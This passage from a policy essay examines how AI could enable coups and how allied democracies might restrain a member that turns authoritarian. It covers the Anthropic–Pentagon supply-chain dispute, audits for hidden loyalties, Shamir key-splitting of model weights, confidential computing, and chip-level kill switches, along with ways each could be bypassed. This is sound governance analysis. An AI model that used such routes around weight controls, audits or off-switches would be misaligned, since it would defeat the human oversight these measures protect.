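Competition between developers could also help, but only while it lasted. If several companies had equally good AI, one company could use its AI to check another's for hidden loyalties, and no leader could easily monopolise the best advice.

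Other institutions can also use AI. A legislature could use it to read every government contract, and a newspaper could use it to look for patterns in who gets prosecuted. This would probably make abuses much easier to discover. It would do less to stop them, because a court that uses AI to write a ruling still needs police or officials to enforce it. If those officials have been replaced by AI that obeys the president, the court's own AI won't help much.

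### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic has already tried to stop its own democratic government from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, both of which could help with a coup. American defence and intelligence agencies have used its Claude models since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for military use always banned both uses. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but kept those two.

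On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the Trump administration's title for the defense secretary), gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

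The government's main argument was that elected leaders should decide how to fight wars, without a company having a veto. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had wanted the Pentagon to call them in real time whenever it needed an exception. He also warned that Anthropic might alter or disable Claude during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that a vital supplier creates uncertainty for the military when it keeps control over lawful uses. The Pentagon said it didn't intend to use Claude for either banned purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

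Anthropic replied that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human control. It also thought AI allowed surveillance of Americans that existing law hadn't anticipated. It accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help with a switch to another supplier. In court, Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its public criticism.

The government has a good point about accountability, since voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Davidson and colleagues also count the heads of AI companies among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. But a promise to use AI only lawfully does little to protect citizens when the law is out of date and the government's own lawyers interpret it.

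### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, although it was free to choose another supplier. The court found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about their draft contract to say "I think we are very close here." The court also found that Anthropic had no way to access, change or shut down Claude once the military had it.

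In the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three judges on a federal appeals court panel in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, sided with the Pentagon on 25 September. They held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. One of the two, Neomi Rao, had called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May, Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. Every frontier model fits that description, so the Pentagon could use similar reasoning against any company it stopped trusting. The technology trade group CCIA warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling left other contractors less certain of their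 own position.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain.

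The dispute isn't evidence that anyone in the government was planning a coup, and it shows that some American checks still work. Anthropic refused a powerful official's demand, criticised the government publicly, and won in one court. But its refusal did little to limit what the Pentagon could do, because other suppliers were available and the ban on the two uses was only a promise in a contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude, so it might never have known if someone had broken that promise.

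The appeals court's attitude to emergencies is also worrying. When it refused in April to suspend the designation, it gave great weight to the "active military conflict." Judges have good reasons to be careful during a war, but a leader trying to seize power would probably claim an emergency, and might get the same deference when it was most dangerous.

### Domestic safeguards

Davidson and colleagues propose many safeguards but accept that a powerful leader could remove a lot of them. The table lists the main safeguards and how a leader might get around each.

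| Safeguard | How it would work | How a leader might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| AI that obeys the law | Developers train it to refuse illegal orders from anyone | Retrain it, use another model, or have government lawyers call the order legal |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Independent experts examine the model, its training data and the code | Keep auditors out on grounds of secrecy |
| Access for legislatures and courts | They learn what the best AI can do and get good AI of their own | Cut off their access, or rely on a loyal majority |
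| Several suppliers | Different developers provide military AI, so none can subvert all of it | Give the illegal work to the most willing supplier |
| No autonomous weapons at home | Only human soldiers may use force against citizens | Repeal the rule or ignore it |
| Shared command | Each officer controls only a few weapons, or several people must approve large operations | Replace the officers with loyal ones |

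Davidson and colleagues are fairly optimistic about contracts as a safeguard, because a government can't change a supplier's terms by itself. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that this optimism is only partly justified, since the Pentagon couldn't make the company rewrite its terms but could punish it and buy AI elsewhere. Terms of service would protect the public much better if every leading company insisted on the same ones.

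Safeguards inside the AI would be harder to remove. Anthropic can't patch a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a replacement. If thousands of military robots ran a model that refused to attack the legislature, a president would first need engineers to retrain or replace it. That might take long enough for lawmakers or judges to act. It would take less time if the government's own project had built the model, because the president would already control the engineers and the weights.

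Such a model also needs rules it can apply in a crisis. "Follow the law" is hard to apply when the president and the courts disagree. A short list of forbidden acts, such as arresting judges or stopping lawmakers from meeting, would be easier to apply. The list wouldn't cover the slow erosion of democracy, much of which is legal, but it would have applied to the South Korean soldiers who entered the National Assembly.

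Audits are most useful if done before a leader opposes them. Once auditors have approved a model, its developer can compute a digital fingerprint of the weights and store copies in several places. Anyone who can still inspect the running model can use the fingerprint to check whether someone has changed it, even if the leader has cancelled all later audits. But an audit for hidden loyalties does not protect against AI that openly obeys the leader.

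Giving legislatures and courts their own AI would help most if they ran it on their own computers. If they used it through a company's account, the government could order the company to close the account, much as it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners in June. They would also have to want to use it, and a legislature whose majority supports the president may prefer not to investigate.

Having several weapons suppliers works well against a company that hides a loyalty in its models, because the other companies' weapons would still be trustworthy. But a president can pick the supplier most willing to comply, so having several would help much more against a president if all their weapons refused the same illegal orders.

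A ban on autonomous weapons at home would keep human soldiers, who can refuse orders, between a president and the public. Davidson and colleagues suggest this tentatively. If the ban were just a law, a president who was already breaking other laws could break it too. It would be stronger if the weapons needed a code held by a court to operate inside the country, or if a court held the kind of off switch Amodei wants, built to work whatever the AI decided. Engineers would have to build in either control before the army bought the weapons.

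Shared command is probably the best protection against a sudden coup, because it restores the need for many people to cooperate. If 500 officers each controlled a few drones, a president would have to persuade or replace most of them, and people would notice. But a president with several years could replace them gradually through normal promotions, so shared command would help much more against a sudden attempt like South Korea's than against slow erosion like Poland's.

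A leader who controls the police and is willing to use force might be able to override any domestic safeguard. Davidson and colleagues still think safeguards could prevent most attempts, because many leaders would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. They also point out that politicians have a reason to agree to limits now, because none of them knows who will be in office when AI becomes powerful enough to help with a coup. That reason will weaken for whoever is president as the technology gets closer. Partners abroad could hold some of the controls so that a president's police couldn't seize them, but the country would then have to trust foreign governments with its defences.

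## What happened when allies broke agreements or changed regime

Countries have shared nuclear secrets, fighter jets and enrichment plants with partners that later broke their promises or changed regime. The other partners usually did better when the offender still needed their supplies and they could deny it access to the shared technology. They did worst when the offender was the strongest partner.

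### Britain and the atomic bomb

In 1941 Britain was ahead of the United States in atomic research. Its scientists had concluded that a bomb was feasible, perhaps within two years, and in October President Roosevelt suggested that the two countries might do the work jointly. Prime Minister Winston Churchill didn't reply until December, and the programmes stayed separate. Within a year the Americans had overtaken the British. In July 1942 John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill that Britain's early work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain would soon have little to offer in a merger. The leading American officials had already decided they didn't need British help, and the United States soon stopped sharing information.

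British officials then estimated that building a bomb alone would take about 20,000 workers and 500,000 tons of steel, and that they would probably finish too late to affect the war in Europe. They recommended asking the Americans again.

Churchill and Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement in August 1943, under which Britain and the United States would pool their resources and exchange information freely. Neither country would use the atomic bomb against third parties, or tell them about it, without the other's consent. In return, the American president could limit Britain's commercial use of atomic energy after the war. British scientists went to work at Los Alamos, where four of them led groups. In September 1944 the two leaders agreed to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat until both countries decided to end it.

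Very few Americans knew about these promises, and Congress wasn't told of either. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, officials couldn't find the American copy of the 1944 document, which someone had apparently misfiled among papers about naval equipment. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which banned sharing atomic secrets with any other country. British scientists still in the United States lost access to papers they had written days earlier. Britain's right to be asked before the United States used the bomb became a right to "prior consultation" in 1945, and Britain formally gave up the original right in January 1948.

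Clement Attlee, Churchill's successor, protested angrily but had little to bargain with apart from a half share of the uranium ore. In January 1947 his government decided to build its own bomb. The scientists who had worked in America brought home much of the necessary knowledge but had gaps in areas such as working with plutonium. Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952. The next month the United States tested a hydrogen device, which left Britain several years behind again. Close cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb.

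Abecassis and colleagues claim that even a project that falls short leaves its members with useful skills, and Britain's experience supports this. But Britain took almost six years to build a bomb after deciding to, and AI developers could move much further ahead in that time. Cooperation also made Britain more dependent on the United States, which in 1962 cancelled Skybolt, a missile Britain had planned to buy for its bombers. Britain had to negotiate for Polaris missiles instead.

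### Iran after the revolution

Iran's 1979 revolution replaced the shah's authoritarian regime with another authoritarian one, but it still shows what a hostile government can do with technology that its predecessor bought as an ally.

Iran's shah had ordered 80 American F-14 fighters, and 79 arrived before the revolution. The United States stopped supplying parts after Iranian militants took its embassy staff hostage in November 1979. Iraq invaded in September 1980. By Iranian accounts, F-14s shot down more than ten Iraqi aircraft that month, so the cutoff hadn't yet disabled the fleet.

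The shortage of parts became much worse as the war went on. Iranian mechanics took parts from some aircraft to keep others flying, while the government smuggled in more and learned to make some itself. American wartime estimates were that only ten or twenty F-14s could fly, but later histories based on Iranian pilots' accounts give higher numbers. The embargo probably grounded much of the fleet, but never all of it. Iran was still flying some of its F-14s after the US Navy retired its own in 2006.

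The embargo also depended on American politics. In 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration secretly sold Iran anti-tank missiles and parts for its air defences, partly to win the release of American hostages in Lebanon. Partners that plan to cut off an authoritarian member need to consider whether they will maintain the cutoff when that member has something they badly want.

Iran had also invested in Eurodif, a consortium that enriched uranium in France. In 1975 Iran acquired an indirect 10% stake, which entitled it to the same share of the output, and it lent more than $1 billion to help build the plant. After the revolution, the new government stopped its payments and demanded its money back, and France kept the uranium. The two countries settled in 1991, and France repaid about $1.6 billion in total, including interest. Iran kept its indirect stake but had no right to any enriched uranium.

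This protection worked fairly well. The plant was on French soil and French engineers ran it, so the revolutionaries inherited a financial claim but no means of enriching uranium. An ally that pays for part of a data centre abroad and uses the model through an account would be in a similar position.

Copied designs were much harder to control. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a uranium enrichment company set up by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. He took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them to make material for nuclear weapons, and his network later sold designs and parts to Iran. Iran got no enriched uranium from the plant it had helped pay for, but it built centrifuges based on designs from Urenco, in which it had no stake.

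### Turkey and the F-35

Turkey joined the American-led project to develop the F-35 fighter in 2002 and planned to buy as many as 100. Its companies did an estimated 6% to 7% of the industrial work, according to *Turkey’s F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s* (Newdick, 2026). In July 2019 Turkey received its first delivery of the S-400, a Russian air-defence system. American officials feared that operating the S-400 alongside the F-35 would help Russia learn the jet's secrets. The United States announced Turkey's removal from the project five days after the delivery, according to Janes' *US to cut ties with Turkey on F-35 programme*.

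The United States could afford to remove Turkey from the F-35 program. The Pentagon expected to spend $500 million to $600 million on moving the work elsewhere, while Turkey would lose more than $9 billion in future orders, according to Israel Hayom's *US boots Turkey off F-35 program over Russian missile deal* (2019). Even $600 million was only about 0.14% of the more than $428 billion the United States expected to spend on buying F-35s.

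Replacing Turkey's suppliers was also slow. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2020) counted 1,005 parts made by Turkish companies, some of which had no other supplier. By December 2019 the programme had found replacements for all of them, but about 15 parts still weren't being made fast enough. The main contractor said that new suppliers would need more than a year to get ready. To avoid delays, the programme planned to keep accepting Turkish parts for aircraft due through 2022, three years after removing Turkey.

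It is hard to say how much delay the removal caused. GAO expected it to worsen shortages, but the number of parts arriving late had already risen from under 2,000 in August 2017 to more than 10,000 in July 2019. The transition would have been much harder if Turkey had stopped deliveries at once, or if it had made something as difficult to replace as a Dutch lithography machine.

The United States could back out of the deal because it had kept the jets on its own soil, including several that Turkey had paid for. Turkey kept the S-400s, and the dispute is still unresolved more than seven years later. In July 2026 President Trump said he would lift the sanctions imposed on Turkey in 2020 (Pamuk and Hayatsever, 2026, *US will lift sanctions on Turkey, possibly sell F-35 fighter jets*). On 1 December he said Turkey had agreed to get rid of the S-400s. The State Department told Newdick that American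 law still bars the sale of the jets while Turkey has the S-400s, and nobody has announced where the S-400s would go. Turkey has meanwhile ordered 20 Eurofighters and is developing its own fighter.

The other F-35 partners punished Turkey in 2019 for buying Russian weapons, which they thought put their military secrets at risk. They had kept building the aircraft with Turkey even though V-Dem had classified the country as an electoral autocracy for several years. An AI coalition might likewise act when its secrets are at risk but not when a member turns authoritarian.

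### American bombs in Greece and Turkey

The United States kept nuclear weapons in Greece throughout the military dictatorship of 1967 to 1974. American soldiers guarded the warheads, and during the 1960s the United States began fitting coded locks to its nuclear weapons in Europe, partly in case an ally's troops seized them. In 1974 the dictatorship backed a coup in Cyprus, and Turkey invaded the island. Greece and Turkey, both NATO members, came close to war, so American forces removed nuclear weapons from the aircraft that both countries kept ready to carry them.

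Turkey's coup attempt of July 2016 was a more direct test. Outside experts estimated that the United States had about 50 nuclear bombs at Incirlik, a Turkish air base. Some plotters used tanker aircraft from the base to refuel jets attacking Ankara. The government defeated the coup, arrested the base's Turkish commander and cut off outside electricity to the base for about a week. American forces ran the base on generators, and the bombs stayed in their underground vaults.

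Guards and locks worked in both countries, but neither host government tried to take the weapons, and both wanted to stay in NATO. The cases are weaker evidence about a host that is willing to fight for what is on its soil. A foreign data centre would be more vulnerable than the bombs in one way, because it needs far more electricity than a vault and the host can cut the supply. But its owners could erase the model weights remotely, while the United States would have had to fly the bombs out through Turkish airspace.

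### The European Union and Hungary

The European Union requires its members to be democracies. Under Article 7 of its main treaty, it can suspend the voting rights of a member that seriously and persistently violates this and other basic values. But every other member's government must first agree that the violation exists, so a single ally can protect the offender.

The European Parliament started the procedure against Hungary in September 2018. National governments held hearings but never held even the preliminary vote, on whether there was a clear risk of a serious breach. That finding needs the support of four-fifths of them. Poland's Law and Justice government was facing the same procedure, and the two countries promised to protect each other. Joint control of AI could have the same problem if two members were becoming less democratic at once.

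Withholding money was easier because it required a large majority of governments rather than unanimity. In December 2022 they froze about €6.3 billion for Hungary over corruption and weak safeguards for EU funds. Xinhua's *EU Commission proposes unlocking 4.2 billion euros in frozen funds for Hungary* (2026) reports that this was 55% of the money committed to three Hungarian programmes. The EU also limited funding for universities run by certain Hungarian trusts, which affected student exchanges and research.

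Viktor Orbán, then prime minister, didn't do enough to get the €6.3 billion released. He also had some leverage because he could veto EU decisions on Ukraine. In December 2023, the day before a summit on opening membership talks with Ukraine, the European Commission released about €10 billion that it had blocked separately. The Commission said that Hungary had met the conditions on judicial independence, but critics thought the Commission was paying Orbán not to use his veto.

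Hungarian voters removed Orbán in April 2026. Turnout was about 80%, the highest since the end of communism, according to The Brussels Times' *EU restores funding to Hungary after anti-corruption reforms* (2026). The new prime minister, Péter Magyar, made recovering the EU funds a priority, and his government says it amended more than 100 pieces of legislation within months. The EU released €4.2 billion on 13 October, according to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026). Most or all of the remaining €2.1 billion had probably expired, since EU rules cancel money that a country leaves unused for too long.

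The EU has been slow both to use Article 7 and to end proceedings under it. The EPP Group, the Parliament's main centre-right group, argues in *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary* that Hungary no longer violates EU values. In September, Euronews' *MEPs on track to end article 7 against Hungary* (2026) suggested that the Parliament would soon agree, but the Socialists have since slowed the effort, according to Euronews' *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* (2026).

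The funding freeze probably helped, but nobody can say how much. It gave Magyar something to promise voters and a strong reason to pass reforms quickly once in office. But Orbán stayed in power for more than three years after the freeze began, and Hungarians had other reasons to vote against him. The opposition could also still win elections in Hungary. The freeze would have had less chance of working if Orbán had been able to use AI to make losing an election impossible.

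### Mercosur and the research on democracy clauses

Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, adopted a democracy clause in 1998. The clause grew partly out of a crisis in Paraguay two years earlier, when General Lino Oviedo defied an order to resign and threatened the elected president. Brazil, Argentina and the United States backed the president, and Oviedo backed down.

In June 2012 Paraguay's Congress impeached President Fernando Lugo and removed him after a trial that lasted about a day. The other Mercosur members suspended Paraguay but imposed no economic sanctions. During the suspension they admitted Venezuela, whose entry Paraguay's Senate had been blocking. Paraguay could return in August 2013, after new elections. Whether Lugo's removal broke Mercosur's democracy clause is debatable, since Congress used a power that the constitution gave it. The suspension was convenient for the governments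 that wanted Venezuela to join. The members of an AI project could be tempted to suspend a troublesome partner for similar reasons.

Mercosur suspended Venezuela under its democracy clause in August 2017, after President Nicolás Maduro's government sidelined the elected legislature. Maduro stayed in power for years afterwards. Venezuela sold its oil mostly to countries outside the bloc, so the other members had little economic influence over him.

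Research on democracy clauses is moderately encouraging. Jon Pevehouse's *Democracy from Above* (2005) found that countries in regional organisations made up mostly of democracies were more likely to become democratic, and that joining such organisations helped new democracies last. Jacob Wobig's *Defending Democracy with International Law* (2015) found that countries covered by democracy clauses had fewer coup attempts. These studies may overstate the effect, because governments already committed to democracy are more willing to join.

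Daniela Donno's *Who Is Punished?* (2010) found that regional organisations often fail to respond to rigged elections when the offender is strategically important or the evidence is unclear. Anna Meyerrose's *The Unintended Consequences of Democracy Promotion* (2020) linked membership of organisations that promote democracy to more backsliding in new democracies. She argues that membership strengthens presidents and prime ministers at the expense of parliaments and parties. A joint AI project might have the same effect, since heads of government would probably make most of the decisions and keep many of them secret.

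Clauses therefore seem to work better against coups than against slow erosion, which partners find harder to recognise. Coup plotters may back down if they expect to lose trade or aid.

### Holding back intelligence

Allies can also respond to a worrying partner by sharing less. In October 2025 the heads of the Netherlands' two intelligence services told the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that they had become more careful about what they shared with the United States and sometimes withheld information. They were concerned about the politicisation of intelligence and possible human rights violations. They said they still worked well with their American counterparts.

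The British restrictions are plausible but less well established than the Dutch ones. CNN, citing unnamed sources, reported in November 2025 that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence about suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean because it thought American strikes on them were illegal. The British government declined to comment, and Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called the story false.

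Both reports describe limits on particular information rather than a break with the United States. Such limits are useful because a government can impose or lift them in a day, without a treaty or a vote. But the United States can do the same with greater effect. In March 2025 it stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week in the middle of a war. An ally that withholds some information can show its disapproval and avoid taking part in something illegal, but it probably can't change American policy.

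### What separated success from failure

| Offender | What it still needed from its partners | Was it the strongest member? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1946 | Some uranium ore | Yes | Restored full cooperation after 12 years |
| Iran, 1979 | Aircraft parts | No | Kept a weakened fleet flying for decades |
| Turkey, 2019 | The jets themselves | No | Still had no F-35s after seven years |
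| Hungary, 2022 | Money | No | Recovered most of it in under four years, under a new government |
| Venezuela, 2017 | Very little | No | Ignored the suspension |

Partners had influence over governments that depended on them for supplies, but they rarely got those governments to change course quickly. Hungary met the EU's conditions only after voters replaced Orbán, and Paraguay returned to Mercosur only after an election. Outside pressure worked fastest against Oviedo in 1996, before he had taken power. Partners in an AI project should therefore expect to protect themselves from an authoritarian member more often than they persuade its leaders to restore democracy.

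Having a practical way to limit or end cooperation mattered at least as much. The United States controlled the jets, so it could remove Turkey from the F-35 program, and France could deny Iran uranium because the enrichment plant was under French control. The EU had no practical way to suspend Hungary's vote, but it could withhold funding.

None of these methods would have worked well against the strongest member. Britain couldn't make Congress reverse the McMahon Act, and had to wait until it had something the Americans valued. Intelsat's members couldn't stop the United States from encouraging private competitors. If the leading country in an AI coalition turned authoritarian, the closest precedent would be Britain's position in 1946, although the American government had no wish to dominate Britain.

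### Why AI is different

An F-14 needs new tyres, engine parts and missiles, so an embargo makes it less useful every year. Model weights don't wear out, so a regime with a full copy could keep using the model as long as it had working chips. Khan's centrifuge designs are a closer comparison to weights, but Pakistan still needed years to build the machines. A regime with the weights and a large data centre could start using the model the same day.

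Chips are more like aircraft, because some fail each year and newer ones are much better. Suppose an expelled member can't buy any more chips, while the other members' computing power grows 2.5-fold a year. After three years, a member that started level with the others would have about one-sixteenth of their computing power (1 ÷ 2.5³). This could stop it from training competitive new models, which would do a lot to protect other countries but much less to protect its own citizens. Iran's ageing jets were still useful against Iraq, and a three-year-old model might be more than good enough to read every citizen's messages.

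The other major difference is time. Britain spent 12 years getting back into American nuclear work, and the EU took more than four years from starting Article 7 to freezing the €6.3 billion. During an intelligence explosion, a country might have only weeks before an offending partner became too powerful to restrain. The country would have to rely on controls already in place, such as having denied the partner access to the weights from the start.

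## Whether partners can restrain a member that turns authoritarian

Suppose, for illustration, that nine democracies build advanced AI together, and that each has an independent 5% chance of turning authoritarian within ten years. If one of them holds the only copy of the model, there is a 5% chance that an authoritarian government will control it. If every member has a copy that it can run by itself, the chance that at least one turns is 37% (1 − 0.95⁹). If running the model requires keys from six members, at least six would have to turn, and the chance of that is about 1 in 870,000.

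The last figure is far too low, because democracies tend to decline at the same time. Suppose instead that there is a one-in-ten chance of a bad decade, and that each member's risk is 35% in a bad decade and about 1.7% otherwise. Each member's average risk is still 5%.

| Who turns authoritarian | Independent risks | Clustered risks |
|---|---|---|
| A sole holder | 5% | 5% |
| At least one of nine members | 37% | 22% |
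| At least four of nine | 0.06% | 3.9% |
| At least six of nine | 0.0001% | 0.5% |

Clustering makes the failure of six members more than 4,000 times as likely, but still only about a tenth as likely as the failure of a sole holder. Sharing copies of the model therefore multiplies the risk, while giving each member a veto reduces it, but only if the vetoes cannot be bypassed. If the host country can run the model without the other members' keys, the risk returns to that country's own 5%, or more if the host is the United States and its democracy is weaker than average.

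The calculation also assumes that only authoritarian members would give their keys to an authoritarian government. Japan, South Korea and Germany might stay democratic and still hand theirs over if an American president threatened to withdraw military protection.

### Sharing access and sharing vetoes

A partner with access can use the model, and one with a veto can also stop others from using it. Giving partners accounts rather than full copies protects the leading country if a junior partner turns authoritarian, but it denies allies the protection against the leading country that full copies would give them.

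*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks everything going in and out. The developer would encrypt the model so that only certain chips, including some owned by an ally, could decrypt it. The ally could then use the model privately for as long as it liked, but it couldn't copy the weights or remove the safeguards.

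Permanent access would have protected allies from an order like the one in June, but if an ally turned authoritarian, its new rulers would keep that access. They couldn't retrain the model to help with a coup, but they could use it for anything the safeguards allowed, which might include sorting through citizens' messages. A reasonable compromise would be to let any six of the nine members together withdraw a country's access. Washington couldn't cut off an ally by itself, but six members could still do so if a junior partner turned authoritarian.

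### Splitting the weights

Forethought suggests dividing control of the encrypted weights with Shamir's secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose three members want to protect the number 7 so that any two of them can recover it. They draw a straight line that starts at a height of 7 and rises by a randomly chosen amount, say 3, with each step. After one, two and three steps its height is 10, 13 and 16, and each member gets one of these points. Any two points determine the line, so two members can trace it back to 7. A member with only one point can draw lines through it from any starting height, so the point doesn't reveal the secret.

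For a rule of six out of nine, the members would use a curve that takes six points to determine. Real systems also do the arithmetic with remainders after dividing by a large prime, so five shares reveal nothing. The members would probably split the short key that decrypts the weights, because the weights themselves are enormous.

The mathematics is very secure, and military force would not help anyone work out the key from five shares. But the model can't run while its weights are encrypted. Once six members have combined their shares, the decrypted weights have to be inside the chips. Forethought would put half of the data centres in the United States, so a model in everyday use might remain decrypted there for years. Splitting the key therefore protects a model much better in storage than in use.

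Modern chips offer some protection even then. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia's recent chips encrypt the data that moves between them. The chips release a session's keys only after an automatic check that the machine is set up as promised. But *CloakLM* (2026) explains that the weights still sit unencrypted in the chips' memory, protected by access controls, because encrypting that memory would slow the model too much. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, finds that designers have given up resistance to physical attacks to make such systems faster. Users therefore have to trust whoever houses the machines, which in an authoritarian turn would be the government they were trying to restrain.

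Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that compromising a single device might be enough to extract a powerful model. They suggest that inspectors take apart one in every thousand new devices. This would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 doctored devices (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), but only a 0.1% chance of catching a single doctored device. Such inspections would therefore work much better against a state that wanted to train a forbidden model on thousands of chips than against one that only wanted to steal a model.

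Splitting the key no longer restrains a member that can train a similar model itself. If algorithms became 2.6 times more efficient each month, as in Forethought's scenario, a government that lost access to a model could build an equivalent three months later with about one-eighteenth of the original compute. It would still need engineers who knew how to build one, but if that government were the United States, many of the project's engineers would already be there.

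### Where the data centres are

Spreading data centres across the members is a cruder safeguard, but it doesn't depend on untested hardware. If the other eight founders equally shared the half of the project's compute located abroad, each would host about 6% of the total. A junior partner that turned authoritarian could seize only that share, and losing it would barely affect the others.

If the United States turned authoritarian, it could seize half of the project's chips. The other eight members would keep the rest, along with enough keys to keep running the model without American consent and use it to defend themselves. But an authoritarian American government could also take over the data centres of American technology companies, so the two sides would be far from equal unless the project owned most of the world's best chips.

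The foreign sites would also need defending. An American government prepared to use force could attack a data centre in Canada or sabotage one in Germany with a cyberattack. Putting data centres in partner countries would probably still deter a government that wanted to avoid a war with its allies. It would help less each year if the United States kept building data centres faster than its partners, although the partners could slow American construction by withholding chips and memory.

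### Kill switches

Davidson of Forethought suggests that allies ask for kill switches on American data centres in return for supplying chips. If the United States later cut them off from its AI, they could destroy the data centres. He also mentions putting the data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as in space. But if a kill switch depends on a signal or an explosive charge, American soldiers who reached the building first could disable it by cutting the cables or removing the charges.

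*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a design that soldiers would find much harder to stop. Like Bostrom's data centres that need regular signed messages from abroad, the chips would work only while they kept receiving permission. Each chip would contain thousands of tiny security circuits, each controlling an essential operation, such as routing data.

When the chip starts, every circuit has an allowance of zero. The circuit produces a random number, which the operator sends to the partners. They sign it with a secret key and return it as a licence. The circuit checks the signature and increases its allowance, which falls with every computation. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit blocks the operation it controls. The host can't reuse an old licence, because each one matches a single random number, and it can't forge a new one without the partners' key,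 even if its soldiers control the building.

A state's engineers would be a greater threat, though they would have to disable most of the circuits on each of many thousands of chips without damaging the rest of the chip. Petrie's main concern is a secret private group with about $1 billion to spend. He treats a state that openly tampers with chips it holds as a harder case. Such a state might have helped to design the chips, or know of weaknesses in the cryptography. The partners would also need to protect their keys. A thief could use them to issue unlimited licences, and if someone destroyed every copy, the chips would stop working permanently.

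Allies would also have to trust the design, and American companies design most of the leading chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two security processors made by different blocs, with the chip locking if their outputs don't match. Petrie also suggests putting some security circuits inside the chip's memory stacks. South Korean companies make most of these stacks, so an ally could in principle build part of the switch, if American customers agreed to buy it.

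The number of partners who can stop the chips matters as much as the engineering. If any one of the nine can do it alone, the illustration that treats their risks as independent gives a 37% chance that at least one authoritarian government will have a switch that affects everyone. That government could demand money or weapons in exchange for leaving the data centres on. Democratic leaders could also misread a crisis and use the switch wrongly. If each of the nine members had a 1% chance per year of using it wrongly, the chance that at least one did so within ten years would be about 60% (1 − 0.99⁹⁰).

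Requiring six signatures for each licence would work better. It would then take four members to stop the chips, so no junior partner could do it alone. This would match the rule that lets four of the other eight founders block a major decision. The chance that four members had turned and could shut down everyone else's AI would be 0.06%, or 3.9% if the risks are clustered. The disadvantage is that four democratic governments would have to oppose Washington together.

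### A switch that partners might be afraid to use

Partners would find a kill switch hardest to use if democracy eroded slowly. Poland's democracy declined for eight years, and for most of that time partners would have had no obvious moment to use one. Waiting would be dangerous, because an American government might use the time to find a way around the switch.

Shutting down the model could also start the conflict that the partners wanted to prevent. American hospitals, banks and armed forces might depend on it, so even the president's domestic opponents might regard a foreign shutdown as an attack and support the government. The president could cite the shutdown as a reason for emergency powers.

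Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use such vetoes regularly. The point would be to give countries that are falling behind enough leverage to negotiate a slowdown or a share of the technology. They compare this to a less explosive version of a proposal in which rival states deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Such deterrence works only if the American government believes its allies would use their vetoes, and allies that depend on American protection might struggle to convince it.

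A narrower veto, covering only new training runs at the frontier, would be easier to use. Aarne and Petrie discuss chips that would always run models already confirmed to be safe, but would need several states' approval for a new frontier training run. The partners could then block a more powerful model without cutting off existing services. This would reduce the danger to other countries, but it would do little for Americans living under an authoritarian government, which could use the existing models against them.

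A switch built into chips would become useful only gradually, because it would mostly have to go into new ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips would keep running for years with few or no such controls. If total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, chips made before the switch was introduced would make up only about 1% of the total after five years (1 ÷ 2.5⁵). But they could still do everything they can do today, and better algorithms would let them do more.

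A state might also find a flaw that lets it secretly escape the controls. Aarne and Petrie warn that it could then refuse to sign the update that fixes the flaw, and become the only member the rules don't bind. The partners could reduce this danger by requiring only six members to approve security updates, since a unanimity rule would let the offender block the fix and keep its advantage.

### Destroying only one's own chips

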